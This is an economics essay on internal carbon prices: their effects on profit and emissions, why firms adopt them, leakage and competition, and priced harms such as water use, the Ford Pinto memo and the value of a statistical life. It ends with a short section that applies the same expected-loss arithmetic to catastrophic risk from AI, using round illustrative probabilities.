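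They attribute the gain to lower production costs, which is possible, because BP made money by stopping leaks. But if the 1.1% means percentage points, a company that earned 7% on its assets would earn 8.1%, a surprisingly large gain from including a carbon price in its calculations. The study covers only 132 companies over five years, so it is weak evidence against the small losses that Lyu and colleagues found in 2,024 companies over eight years. The safest reading is that the effect on profit is small and could be positive or negative.

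*Is internal carbon pricing an agent of change in the green transition?* (2026), a study of 57 companies from 2009 to 2021, reports that after adopting an internal carbon price, companies reduced their emissions "by 2.677 times" compared with their levels before 2014. Taken literally, this is a fall of more than 100%, which is impossible unless the companies removed more carbon from the air than they emitted.

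The 2.677 figure is probably a regression coefficient that someone has misread as a multiple. The study also gives reductions of 2.351 times for Scope 1 and 0.326 times for Scope 2, which add up to exactly 2.677. Multiples would not add up like that, but coefficients measured in the same units, such as millions of tonnes, would. A fall of 2.677 million tonnes might be large for one company and trivial for another, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing the companies' starting emissions.

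The study's design also limits what it can show. Its 741 observations cover 57 companies in each of 13 years, so the sample excludes any company that went bankrupt, merged or stopped reporting during that period. Comparing emissions with their level before 2014 also counts the effects of everything else that changed afterwards, including cheaper solar power and cleaner electricity grids, as effects of the internal price. The study found larger cuts where companies had also committed to renewable energy and other abatement measures, which could mean that those measures caused the cuts.

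*Does Internal Carbon Pricing Enhance Productivity?*, by Khandelwal and Khandelwal, compares 3,928 listed American companies. Those that disclosed an internal carbon price produced about 4.9% more output per combined unit of labour and capital than those that did not. The gap was larger in states with a carbon pricing policy and among companies with more cash.

A gap of 4.9% is too large to be a plausible effect of the internal carbon price. For a company with $1 billion of sales, it would mean about $49 million more output from the same workers and machines. Well-managed companies probably both run efficient factories and fill in climate questionnaires, which could explain the association the study describes.

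### A study that could settle the question

Studies so far show that companies with internal carbon prices divide their investment differently from other companies, and that legal carbon prices influence whether companies adopt an internal price and how high they set it. Evidence on whether internal prices reduce emissions is mixed and weak. The causal evidence is mostly about why companies adopt internal prices rather than the effects of those prices.

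Studies of carbon taxes can compare companies much more fairly than studies of internal prices, because a government decides who pays a tax, whereas companies choose whether to adopt an internal price. *Carbon Taxation, Firm Performance, and Labor Demand* (Karlsson, 2026) studied a Swedish reform that raised the effective carbon tax for only some manufacturing companies between 2011 and 2018. It compared them with other companies using official records and found that the reform reduced emissions by about 30%. The result does not carry over to internal prices, because a tax, unlike an internal price, takes money out of the company.

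A randomized test of an internal carbon price would require a company to give up some choice over which sites pay it. A bank or retailer with several hundred branches could draw lots to decide which ones pay an internal fee for the first two years, then charge the rest. All the branches would have the same owner, climate target and head office, so none of these could explain a difference between the groups. The company would compare metered energy use rather than its own estimates.

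The test would need many more sites than Yale's 20 buildings. If energy use at a typical site varies by 10% for unrelated reasons, the test would need about 175 sites in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3% saving. Adjusting for each site's past energy use would reduce that number.

Shadow prices need a different test, because a company makes too few large investments to randomly assign the price among them. It could instead record the value of every proposal with and without the carbon price before deciding on it, and publish how many decisions the price changed. This would miss proposals that managers dropped or redesigned before submitting them. To catch some of those, the company could introduce the price in different divisions in different years, in random order, and compare what each division proposed before and after.

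## Who bears the cost, and what competitors do

An internal carbon price costs almost nothing unless it changes a firm's decisions. When it does, somebody loses money, because the firm turns down profitable factories or buys more expensive electricity. A firm is unlikely to keep doing this unless it gets something in return or the people who lose money accept the loss.

### Six reasons, and the price each supports

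Aldy and colleagues treat the return as a benefit to the firm for each tonne it avoids. If avoiding a tonne is worth $20 to the firm through extra sales, easier recruitment or better relations with a regulator, the firm gains from every cut that costs less than $20 a tonne, as it would under a $20 carbon tax. The benefit per tonne is therefore the highest internal price it can justify.

| Reason | Highest price it supports | If nobody expects a law |
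|---|---|---|
| Overlooked waste | Zero, since the cuts pay for themselves | Zero |
| Expected law | The legal price the firm expects | Zero |
| Heading off a law | Less than the law would cost | Zero |
| Customers and staff who care | What they give up, in higher prices or lower wages, per tonne avoided | Survives |
| Owners who care | The part of the damage that owners count as their own concern | Survives |
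| Reputation | The loss the firm expects to avoid per tonne | Survives if outsiders can see the emissions |

Pollution is sometimes a sign of inefficiency, so that cutting one cuts the other. Lyon calls this possibility "win/win" in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts*. BP's leaks were an example.

If a firm bases its internal carbon price on the law it expects, the price depends on how likely that law is. A 40% chance of a $50 tax from 2035 justifies a price of $20 from 2035 and none before then. Some firms say that their commitments depend on policy. Aldy and colleagues quote the power company Constellation Energy, which promises carbon-free generation by 2040 "subject to policy support and technology advancements".

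A firm can also cut emissions to stop a law from passing. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) start from the expense of campaigning for a law. Suppose the dye works makes ten batches a week and the fishery could win a limit of seven. The limit would save the fishery $1,050 a week and cost the works $600, but the campaign would cost the fishery the equivalent of $400 a week. If the works does nothing, the fishery campaigns and comes out $650 a week ahead. If the works voluntarily gives up two batches, it loses $300 and the fishery gains $700. The limit would then be worth only another $350 to the fishery, less than the campaign costs, so the fishery doesn't campaign. Both are better off than if the fishery had campaigned for the law, but the works makes eight batches instead of seven. The works has to give up less when campaigning is harder.

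Maxwell and colleagues found that firms released fewer toxic chemicals where the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. Members of these groups are also customers, employees and neighbours, so firms' concern for their reputation could explain some of the effect. For trade associations, at least, there is direct evidence of a wish to avoid regulation. In the 1990s the Edison Electric Institute, which represents American power companies, argued that its members' voluntary goals made regulation unnecessary. Bento and colleagues note that an internal carbon price can also signal to governments that regulation is unnecessary.

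Heading off a law works best for a firm that is alone or in a small group. If thirty dye works line a river, each would prefer that the other twenty-nine make the cuts needed to prevent the law.

Reputation can give a firm reason to price a harm even without any law. Suppose every 10,000 tonnes of emissions a company cuts lowers the chance of a $50 million boycott by 0.2 percentage points. Those cuts are worth $100,000, or $10 a tonne. But the boycotters have to be able to see the cuts. If they see only the company's announcement of an internal price, the announcement lowers the risk of a boycott and the cuts don't lower it further. Innes and Sam (2008) list boycotts among the reasons for voluntary cuts, along with avoiding liability and attracting fewer inspections. They add that a firm may want strict standards because these raise its rivals' costs. Liability, inspections and standards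 all depend on law, so those reasons don't apply where there is none.

When no government is likely to price a harm, a firm's remaining reasons to charge itself for it are customers, staff, owners and reputation. American firms became less likely to use an internal price after 2017, which suggests that these reasons were not enough for many of them.

### Whose money the manager spends

Owners are the hardest of these groups to assess, because economists disagree about whether managers should spend owners' money on reducing harm at all. Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argues that a manager works for the shareholders, who generally want as much profit as they can get within the law and ordinary ethical custom. He argues, for example, that a manager who spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interest justifies is spending other people's money. The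 shareholders pay if returns fall, the customers if prices rise, and the staff if wages fall. The manager is "in effect imposing taxes" and deciding how to spend them, without having been elected to do either.

Although Friedman wrote before internal carbon fees existed, the description fits them closely. He would not have objected to a price that forecasts a tax, since that serves profit. His objection applies to a price based on damage. He also doubted that managers could set such a price well, because they know how to run the business but have no special knowledge of how much harm it does or how much of the remedy the company should pay for. Damage estimates range from about $30 to more than $800 a tonne, which lends his doubt some support.

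Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People who pay extra for an electric car because they worry about pollution would presumably accept a slightly lower dividend to reduce it. Friedman argued that the company should earn the money and let shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the company can do no better than its shareholders, as with gifts to charity, but disagree when preventing harm costs less than repairing it. For a shareholder troubled by mass shootings, stopping the company from selling high-capacity magazines may do more than spending the dividend from those sales on gun control.

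In their model, each owner puts a weight λ, between 0 and 1, on the damage the company does to others. Suppose a company can earn $150 million and do $60 million of damage, or earn $100 million and do none. The clean choice costs $50 million, so an owner votes for it only if 60λ is more than 50, or λ is above 5/6. By the same rule, if a tonne of emissions does damage D and costs k to avoid, owners vote to avoid it when k is less than λD, which makes λD the internal price. With D at $185, owners whose λ is 0.15 would support a price of about $28, close to the median that companies report. Few companies have asked their owners, so this shows only how little concern for others would justify the typical price.

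Carbon is a hard test for the argument because the harm is unusually easy to repair. Hart and Zingales doubt that shareholders could find a project that is the reverse of drilling for oil, but a carbon credit is sold as nearly that. Cancelling the $100 million factory from the earlier example would cost about $15.50 for each tonne avoided. If a $14 credit really offset a tonne, owners who care about the climate should want the company to build the factory and either buy credits or pay the owners the money to do so. If only one credit in four is real, offsetting a tonne costs $56, and they should want the company to cancel the factory. The heat-recovery unit, at about $12 a tonne, is worth fitting in either case.

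So the reply to Friedman holds for carbon if the company can avoid a tonne for less than λD and for less than a genuine credit costs, and if no rival emits the tonne instead. Owners who could undo the harm also may not do so. Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. Shareholders who never face the choice may similarly keep the dividend.

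For this reason, Hart and Zingales want companies to put such choices to a shareholder vote. Owners who care only about money can then vote against the internal price, and the manager no longer decides alone. This answers Friedman's complaint about managers, but he had also objected to shareholder campaigns because they make outvoted shareholders contribute against their will. Those shareholders can sell, though the share price may already have fallen.

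Without a vote, even shareholders who care about the harm may sell to a bidder who will drop the internal price on it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if run clean and $150 million if run dirty. A bidder who would run it dirty offers $120 million, and says that anyone who refuses will have to accept less once the deal is done. Each small shareholder reasons that one sale will not decide the outcome, and sells. Nobody has the same incentive to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would pay $150 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They think it is weaker than it was, since American law now makes it hard to offer late sellers much less, and takeover defences often force a vote. But many boards still believe that they have a duty to maximise market value.

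### When a rival takes the business

Suppose a firm makes a product that emits one tonne per unit. Its internal carbon price leads it to make 100 fewer units, which cuts its emissions by 100 tonnes. A rival with an older plant makes 80 of those units instead, emitting 1.5 tonnes on each, or 120 tonnes in total. Customers go without the other 20. World emissions rise by 20 tonnes, although the firm can truthfully report a cut of 100.

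Economists call the emissions that move to rivals leakage. As a fraction of the firm's cut, leakage is the share of the lost output that rivals take over, multiplied by their emissions per unit relative to the firm's. If a firm gives up 100 units that emit one tonne each, and a rival makes 80 of them at 1.5 tonnes each, leakage is 120% and total emissions rise by 20 tonnes. With that rival, giving up output lowers total emissions only if the rival takes over less than two thirds of it. If the rival emitted half a tonne per unit instead, taking over 80 units would add 40 tonnes, and total emissions would fall by 60.

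Leakage is small under any of these conditions:

- The firm cuts its emissions per unit and keeps its customers, so there is nothing for a rival to take over.
- Rivals have no spare capacity and cannot cheaply add any.
- Customers do not regard the rival's product as a close substitute, and buy less instead.
- Rivals are much cleaner than the firm.
- Rivals work under a fixed cap on emissions that the firm is not under, so that their extra output uses permits somebody else would have used.

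The last condition works against a firm that is itself under the cap. If the firm voluntarily cuts emissions, it frees permits for others to use. Unless the firm or the government cancels those permits, leakage can reach 100% even if the firm loses no customers.

A firm that cares about total harm should therefore charge itself in full for emissions it could remove from each unit, but less for emissions it could avoid only by making fewer units. In the earlier example, the heat-recovery unit cuts emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year without reducing sales. Cancelling the factory may not reduce total emissions at all, since a rival with no carbon price would value the same project at $20.8 million and might build it.

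This reasoning is open to abuse. In *The Morality of Markets*, Dewatripont and Tirole (2023) collect cases where people justify harm by saying that someone else would do it anyway, including arms sales to dictators and doctors overprescribing opioids. The firm that profits from the excuse usually estimates the leakage itself, and it can easily assume that a rival would take over all the business it gave up. Hart and Zingales ask whether it is morally acceptable to do harm because others would otherwise do it, but they leave the question open. AI developers face the same question.

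### How much harm caring customers correct

Customers can solve part of the problem if they will pay more for the cleaner product. *Retailing public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2007) models how much of the problem they can solve in a fully competitive market. In the model, some customers care about a shared benefit, such as cleaner air, and others do not. Any firm can enter, choose a price and promise a certain amount of the benefit with each unit sold.

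Two kinds of firm survive competition. One sells a plain product at cost to customers who don't care how clean it is. The other sells a cleaner product to customers who do care, at a price higher by exactly the extra cost. Neither kind makes a profit, so the customers who care bear the whole extra cost and nobody else loses anything.

The market corrects little of the harm, however, because each caring customer also enjoys the clean air that the others pay for. Suppose avoiding a tonne costs $50, and each of 1,000 caring customers values the Gth tonne avoided at 100/G dollars. Together they would gain from avoiding up to 2,000 tonnes, since the 2,000th is worth 5 cents to each of them, or $50 in all. But the third tonne is worth only about $33 to any one customer, so nobody will pay for it and the market avoids only two.

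Suppose n customers care about emissions, each values avoiding one more tonne at f′(G), and avoiding a tonne costs α. The market cuts emissions until f′(G) = α, the same result as if each customer had made a separate donation, but the best outcome for the group is where n·f′(G) = α. So caring customers support an internal price equal to what one of them would pay to avoid one more tonne, however many of them there are.

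Real customers may do better than those in the model if they enjoy doing their part, whatever the total. Besley and Ghatak find that allowing for this leaves their conclusions essentially unchanged. They also cite British survey data from 2005, in which 83% of consumers intended to shop ethically on a regular basis and about 5% did so consistently. Their model also matters for firms that hope to complement the law, because caring customers pay for one tonne less when the government avoids another tonne.

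### Whether competition wears ethics down

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, looks at owners instead of customers. He assumes that owners value decent conduct but will give up less income for it when they are poorer. If one firm hires children because they are cheaper, it can lower its price. Its competitors then have to lower theirs, which reduces their owners' incomes and makes those owners less willing to pay for adult workers, so the practice can spread without any owner becoming greedier.

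On this view, a firm with a comfortable profit can stick to its principles for longer. Shleifer's example is Nike, which earns extra profit from its brand and so can give in to protesters. He is still optimistic about the very long run, because competition makes societies richer, and richer societies spend more on ethical conduct.

Dewatripont and Tirole reply that competition has two effects, which can cancel out. When competition is fiercer, a firm loses more customers if it raises its price to cover the cost of reducing harm, but it also makes less profit on each sale, so each lost customer matters less. Suppose a shirtmaker could switch to a cleaner dye for $2 a shirt, sparing other people $10 of harm per shirt. If the owner counts 30% of that harm, the switch is worth $3 per shirt to the owner and costs $2. Both amounts grow in proportion to the number of shirts, so the owner makes the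 same choice whether the firm sells a thousand or a million.

Under this reasoning, a firm's level of care depends on the sum of the weights that everyone involved puts on the harm. If customers, staff, investors and the owner-manager each count 5% of the $185 damage from a tonne of emissions, the firm will pay up to 20% of that damage, or $37, to avoid emitting the tonne.

The result holds only if firms care in proportion to the harm, the cost of cleaner production rises in proportion to output, and prices can move freely. It fails when a regulator fixes the price, as with taxis in many cities, or when a firm is close to making a loss. If competition leaves the shirtmaker only $1.50 on each shirt, it cannot afford a dye that adds $2 per shirt, however much it cares about the harm. The most principled firms reach that point first because their standards cost the most. Dewatripont and Tirole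 therefore suggest sheltering those firms from intense competition instead of weakening competition for everyone.

The two sides therefore agree about firms with no profit to spare. For firms that still have some, they disagree about whether the 30% stays constant as the owner gets poorer. If it falls to 15%, the cleaner dye is worth only $1.50 to the owner, who goes back to the dirty one. The survey found that companies with high profits per tonne tend to set higher fees, which fits Shleifer better because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. This is weak evidence, though, because the companies chose to take part.

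The danger of running out of profit differs a lot between industries. The figures from Patch, BCG and Oxford Net Zero imply a profit of about $500 per tonne emitted in transport and more than $20,000 in technology. A transport firm that spent $185 on every tonne would give up more than a third of its profit, while a technology firm would give up less than 1%.

### Agreeing on a common price

If all the rivals charged themselves the same internal price, none would lose business to the others. Besley and Ghatak show that customers who care about the harm would all gain from a somewhat higher standard than the market provides. But any firm could then win those customers by offering a slightly lower standard at a lower price, so someone has to prevent this undercutting.

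Suppose an agreement is worth $1 million a year to a firm, perhaps because it prevents a stricter law. By cheating, the firm could save another $3 million a year until the others found out and the agreement collapsed. At a discount rate of 8%, cheating pays if the others take four years to find out, but not if they take three. An agreement is therefore more likely to last when there are few firms, their emissions are easy to check and newcomers cannot easily enter. It must also include the firms that would otherwise take over the business, or leakage will undo it.

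Competition law rules out some of these agreements. The European Union bans agreements between competitors that restrict competition, unless the benefits are large enough and customers get a fair share of them. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, competitors can usually agree on internal conduct, such as how warm to keep their offices, and this would probably include a common fee on business travel. Agreeing on how much of the cost to add to selling prices would count as price-fixing. A shared environmental standard is fairly safe if it meets several conditions, including that either it does not raise prices significantly or the firms involved have no more than 20% of the market. A standard that raises prices significantly is therefore safest when firms with at least 80% of the market stay outside it and can undercut those that follow it.

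The Dutch competition authority came close to pricing harm when it examined a plan by supermarkets and poultry producers to stop selling the cheapest chicken. In 2015 it reported that consumers valued the better treatment of the birds and the environmental gains at 82 cents a kilo, while the plan would cost them €1.46. It concluded that the benefits did not justify the restriction. A test that counted the benefit to the chickens might have favored the plan.

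Agreements can also set the price of harm too low. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete by cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

American law gives less room to arguments about public benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a ban that the engineers' professional society had placed on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. The law does generally allow competitors to lobby together for a tax or a standard, which would apply to every firm in the country, including those that would have refused to join an agreement.

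## Internal prices on harms other than carbon

American carmakers put prices on deaths in the early 1970s, decades before internal carbon prices became common. They used these shadow prices to decide whether a safer fuel tank or door latch was worth its cost, and juries punished them for it. Companies that price water, farmland or air pollution have had far less trouble, because the people harmed rarely go to court. But there is little evidence that those prices have changed what the companies do.

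### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people each own a heater that gives them a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $100 to remove the risk. On average, the heaters will kill one of them. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent that one expected death, so their value of a statistical life is $10 million. In general the value is w/Δp, where w is what a person would pay and Δp is the reduction in that person's risk of death.

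The $10 million figure adds up what many people would pay for a little more safety before anyone knows who will die, and is not a sum for which any of the owners has agreed to die.

Economists mostly infer the value from wages, because dangerous jobs tend to pay more than otherwise similar safe ones. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) gives the example of a worker who earns an extra $910 a year for a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $9.1 million. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped bring the measure into American government, estimated it at $10 million in 2018 (Vanderbilt University, *Putting a price tag on a person’s life could make America safer*, 2018).

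American transport officials use the value of a statistical life to decide whether safety rules, such as those on roof strength and tyre-pressure monitors, are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current figure of $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure for prices and incomes. For risks that shorten life only slightly, economists can instead value a single year of life. Viscusi's latest estimate for a year is $600,000 to $800,000, according to an abstract in *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (Solum, 2026).

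Other agencies have been less consistent in how they value harms. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission began valuing a child's life at twice an adult's, and in February 2026 it went back to a single value, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone, because it considered the estimates too uncertain. The agency had earlier estimated that cutting fine particles saved more than 230,000 lives a year, according to GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of* (2026).

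The EPA said that it would still consider the health effects, but according to a critical commentary in Mother Jones, *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic to let nasty industries foul* (2026), it left them out of several later rules, including one on coal and oil power plants. Carrier Management (2026) quotes Viscusi as calling a zero value for expected lives saved "unprecedented". A firm that copies a regulator's value of life can therefore lose its benchmark, as firms that relied on the US government's social cost of carbon did.

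Few firms state their own figure for the value of a statistical life, and Viscusi found no evidence that this value had driven any corporate safety decision. Legal compensation for a death leaves most of the value unpriced, because courts base awards mainly on the earnings the family has lost, and the value of a statistical life is roughly eight to ten times a worker's lifetime earnings.

### The environmental accounts of Puma and Kering

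In 2011 the sportswear company Puma published an "environmental profit and loss account", which estimated in euros the damage that it and its suppliers had done in 2010. For each kind of harm, Puma estimated a quantity, such as tonnes of gas or hectares of land, and multiplied it by the damage per unit. It valued the damage from greenhouse gases at €66 a tonne.

| Harm | Estimated damage, 2010 |
|---|---|
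| Greenhouse gases | €47 million |
| Water use | €47 million |
| Land use | €37 million |
| Air pollution | €11 million |
| Waste | €3 million |
| Total | €145 million |

The total came to 72% of Puma's net profit that year. About 6% of the damage came from Puma's own operations, and more than half came from producing raw materials such as leather and cotton. Puma's parent company, now called Kering, extended the method to its other brands, including Gucci, and added water pollution. It put the group's damage for 2013 at €773 million, about 8% of sales.

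Nobody paid any of this money, just as nobody pays a shadow price, so the accounts could matter only by changing what people chose to buy and make.

The best example of a decision comes from Stella McCartney, a fashion brand that Kering then half owned. The brand found that cashmere made up a tiny fraction of its materials by weight but caused a large share of their environmental damage, partly because goats strip the grassland they graze. It stopped buying new cashmere and switched to yarn made from factory waste. This is the brand's own account, and because it already refused to use leather, it might have given up cashmere without an estimate of the damage in euros.

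Puma also used the method to compare products. It put the damage from a pair of its ordinary suede trainers at €4.29 and from a biodegradable pair at €2.95. Customers showed little interest in the biodegradable range, and Puma soon dropped it.

Kering later aimed to cut its damage per euro of sales by 40% between 2015 and 2025, and reported reaching the goal about four years early. The target is weaker than it looks because a luxury company can lower that ratio by charging more for the same handbag.

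### An internal price for water

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, has reported appraising investments with a notional water price of 1 Swiss franc per cubic metre where water is plentiful and 5 francs where it is scarce. Suppose a dairy in a dry region could buy a recycling unit for 500,000 francs that saves 50,000 cubic metres of water a year. If the local utility charges half a franc per cubic metre, the unit saves 25,000 francs a year and takes 20 years to pay for itself, compared with two years at Nestlé's price of 5 francs.

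A damage price for carbon should be the same everywhere, but one for water should depend on where the water is taken. Taking a cubic metre from a full river does almost no harm, while taking it from a failing aquifer may help to dry up a village's wells. Nestlé's two rates roughly account for this difference. They also make sense for a firm with no concern for the village, since its factory in a dry region may one day lose its own supply.

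### The Ford memo

In 1973 two Ford engineers, E. S. Grush and C. S. Saunby, calculated whether it was worth changing vehicles to prevent fuel leaks in rollovers.

| | Number | Value or cost each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
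| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Cost of the change | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | $137.5 million |

The memo became famous as the calculation by which Ford chose to let drivers of the Pinto, its cheap small car, burn to death. The law professor Gary Schwartz corrected this account in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. Ford's engineers wrote the memo for the federal road safety agency, which was considering a stricter rule on fuel leaks. It covered cars and light trucks from all manufacturers and counted fires after rollovers, whereas the Pinto was notorious for catching fire when hit from behind. The memo's $200,000 figure was close to an estimate the agency had published in 1972, which consisted mostly of lost earnings. Viscusi instead traces the figure to court awards, which also depend mainly on lost earnings.

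The Pinto lawsuit arose from a 1972 crash in which a car hit a Pinto that had stopped on a California freeway. The driver died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, suffered severe burns. A jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, and the judge cut them to $3.5 million. According to Viscusi, the memo served in court as evidence that Ford had a callous disregard for life. But the appeal judgment relied mainly on Ford's crash tests and other company papers, including a recommendation to delay fuel-tank protection until 1976 to save $20.9 million.

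Mark Dowie's 1977 magazine article *Pinto Madness*, which made the memo famous, estimated that Pinto fires had killed at least 500 people. Schwartz used the safety agency's count of 27 deaths in fires after rear-end crashes.

Schwartz was right about the memo's purpose, but the memo's price for a death was still far too low. The benefits of the change would have exceeded its costs at any price above about $690,000, and the Department of Transportation's current figure is worth about $2 million in 1973 money. Americans were poorer then and would have paid less for safety, but the costs would have exceeded the benefits only if they would have paid about a third of today's figure or less.

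General Motors made the same mistake. In a 1973 analysis for the company, Edward Ivey also used $200,000 per death and concluded that preventing fatal fuel fires was worth $2.20 per new car. Lawyers for a burned family later argued that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 a car. Viscusi instead uses $7 million per death, a figure from research around the time of the trial, which raises the benefit to $77 a car, or about $20 in 1973 money. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered the company to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages.

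### How mock jurors reacted

Viscusi lists ten punitive awards above $100 million against American carmakers, and in five of those cases the company had done an analysis of this kind. That could be because lawyers in the largest cases search hardest for such documents. *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi 2000) tested whether the analysis itself provokes jurors, using an experiment with almost 500 people eligible for jury service.

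The participants read about a car with a dangerous electrical system. A better design would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten deaths, at $4 million per death. The company had not adopted it, and a court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation. Groups of participants read different versions of how the company had made its decision, then said whether they would add punitive damages and, if so, how much. The last two rows of the table come from a second experiment, with 206 people.

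| What the company had done | Share favouring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis at $800,000 per death, the court award | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis at $3 million per death, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company did not use | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

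The better design cost more than the regulator's $3 million for each death it would prevent, so a company following the regulator's method would have been right to leave it out. Yet the median award against that company was ten times the median award against a company that had done no calculation. Viscusi attributes this to jurors treating the company's own figure as a starting point and feeling that a punishment had to exceed it.

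The size of the effect is uncertain, because people choosing a punishment tend to pick round numbers, and a median can jump from one round number to the next. With about 100 people in a group, the fall from 85% to 76% could be due to chance. The participants also read short descriptions instead of hearing a trial, and no judge reduced their awards, whereas a judge did reduce the award in Grimshaw's case. Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticises related research by Viscusi and the psychologist Reid Hastie as a basis for changing the law. Exxon, which was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over an oil spill, had helped fund some of Viscusi's earlier work on punitive damages.

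The finding is plausible. MacCoun replied to Viscusi in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that it should surprise nobody after the controversy over the Pinto. Viscusi's later work suggests that better jury instructions won't easily solve the problem. In an experiment reported in *Punitive Damages* (Viscusi 2002), mock jurors would not or could not follow instructions written to produce efficient awards.

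### Why a price on deaths is harder to write down

A factory's carbon emissions are almost certain, and engineers can forecast them from its fuel use. A car's badly placed fuel tank only raises the chance that someone will burn to death, so a company that prices the harm has to multiply the value it assigns to a death by a probability it may know poorly.

Ford's engineers compared spending $11 on each of 12.5 million vehicles with 180 expected deaths, but a jury deciding a case after a crash compares $11 with the harm to one particular person. In a case about an escalator accident, the American judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the injured passenger appears "as a person, not a probability". The people whom the same design protected never appear in court, because nobody knows who they are.

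A written carbon price is much safer for a company than a written price for deaths, because victims of climate change can seldom show that one company's emissions caused their loss. When ExxonMobil had to defend its two carbon prices in court, the state accused it of misleading investors, not of harming anyone through its emissions. CDP asks companies to disclose their carbon prices, but a lawyer might advise a carmaker never to calculate a price for deaths. An AI developer that wrote down a price for the deaths its systems might cause would be in a legal position closer to the carmaker's.

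General Motors' ignition switch shows what can happen when a company avoids the calculation. The switch could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the power and could disable the airbags. In 2007 the company estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, and it did not recall the cars until 2014. Viscusi found no sign that it had estimated how many people the switch would kill. The company attributed thirteen deaths to the defect. At the $9.1 million per death that regulators then used, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, more than the estimated cost of the recall. A recall in 2007 could not have saved people who had already died, but the administrator of the company's settlements had accepted fifty death claims by January 2015.

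A General Motors memo told staff to avoid words such as "defect" and "safety" in reports. Viscusi suspects that the company had learned from earlier verdicts not to put such things in writing, but he concedes that nobody has established the link. Ordinary bad management could explain much of it.

### Legal protection for companies that use the regulator's price

Viscusi proposes that companies adopt the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life and get legal protection for doing so. If a company followed the government's procedures and found that a safety measure cost more than it was worth, it could use the analysis in its defence, but plaintiffs could not introduce it. A company that found the measure worthwhile and left it out anyway would get no protection.

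He would also make penalties depend on the value of life. If regulators catch only one hidden defect in ten, the penalty for each death would be ten times the value of a statistical life. For General Motors' thirteen deaths, this comes to $1.18 billion, compared with a legal maximum of $35 million.

A carmaker that refuses to put a price on life still has to stop adding safety features at some point, unless it makes every car as safe as possible. Some people object to pricing life at all, and Ivey himself wrote in his analysis that "a human fatality is really beyond value, subjectively".

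Consent is a harder problem, because the value of a statistical life comes largely from workers who accept a risk in return for pay, while the owner of a car with a hidden defect never agreed to the risk. In one study that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay $1.04 more for an insecticide that cut the risk of injury by 5 in 10,000. When the researchers offered one that raised the risk by 1 in 10,000, 77% refused to buy it, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, that discount is about fourteen times what shoppers would pay for a reduction. Viscusi thinks part of this response may be overreaction, and he keeps the ordinary value of a statistical life as the benchmark, though he allows that it may be a minimum.

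The protection would also fix the price of a death but let the company estimate how many deaths to expect. At $2 million per death, roughly today's figure in 1973 money, Ford's $137.5 million change would have been worth making if it prevented 70 deaths, but not if it prevented 60. A company that wanted to avoid the cost would only need a reason to forecast 60, much as a project team can raise its sales forecast to get past a carbon price. Viscusi suggests that the department could review and approve the analyses, which would help if its staff could check the forecasts as well as the arithmetic.

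The regulator's price can also be wrong. Ford's engineers valued a death at close to the figure the safety agency had published, so this rule might have protected their memo in 1973. Yet that value was less than a third of what would have justified the change.

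## Calculating an internal price for catastrophic AI risk

A developer of advanced AI could price catastrophic risk much as Ford's engineers priced fuel fires, by multiplying expected deaths by a value per death. The deaths could run to millions or billions, though, and a single decision would change only the chance that they happen. If Δp is the change that a decision makes in the probability of a catastrophe, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, then

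charge = Δp × L.

The charge is the change in expected harm, Δp × L, where Δp is the change in the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss in dollars if one occurs. Δp corresponds to the tonnes emitted under a carbon price, and L to the price per tonne. A developer that releases a riskier model incurs the charge. A month of extra testing lowers the probability, so it earns a credit, and the developer should be willing to pay up to the amount of the credit for the testing.

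### Two illustrations

The probabilities below are round numbers picked to show the arithmetic, and nobody has estimated them for a real model. Both columns use a value of $10 million per life, close to the figures American agencies use.

| | A disaster that kills 10 million | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Added probability | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if it happens | 10 million | 8 billion |
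| Expected deaths | 100 | 8,000 |
| Loss if it happens | $100 trillion | $80,000 trillion |
| Charge for the decision | $1 billion | $80 billion |

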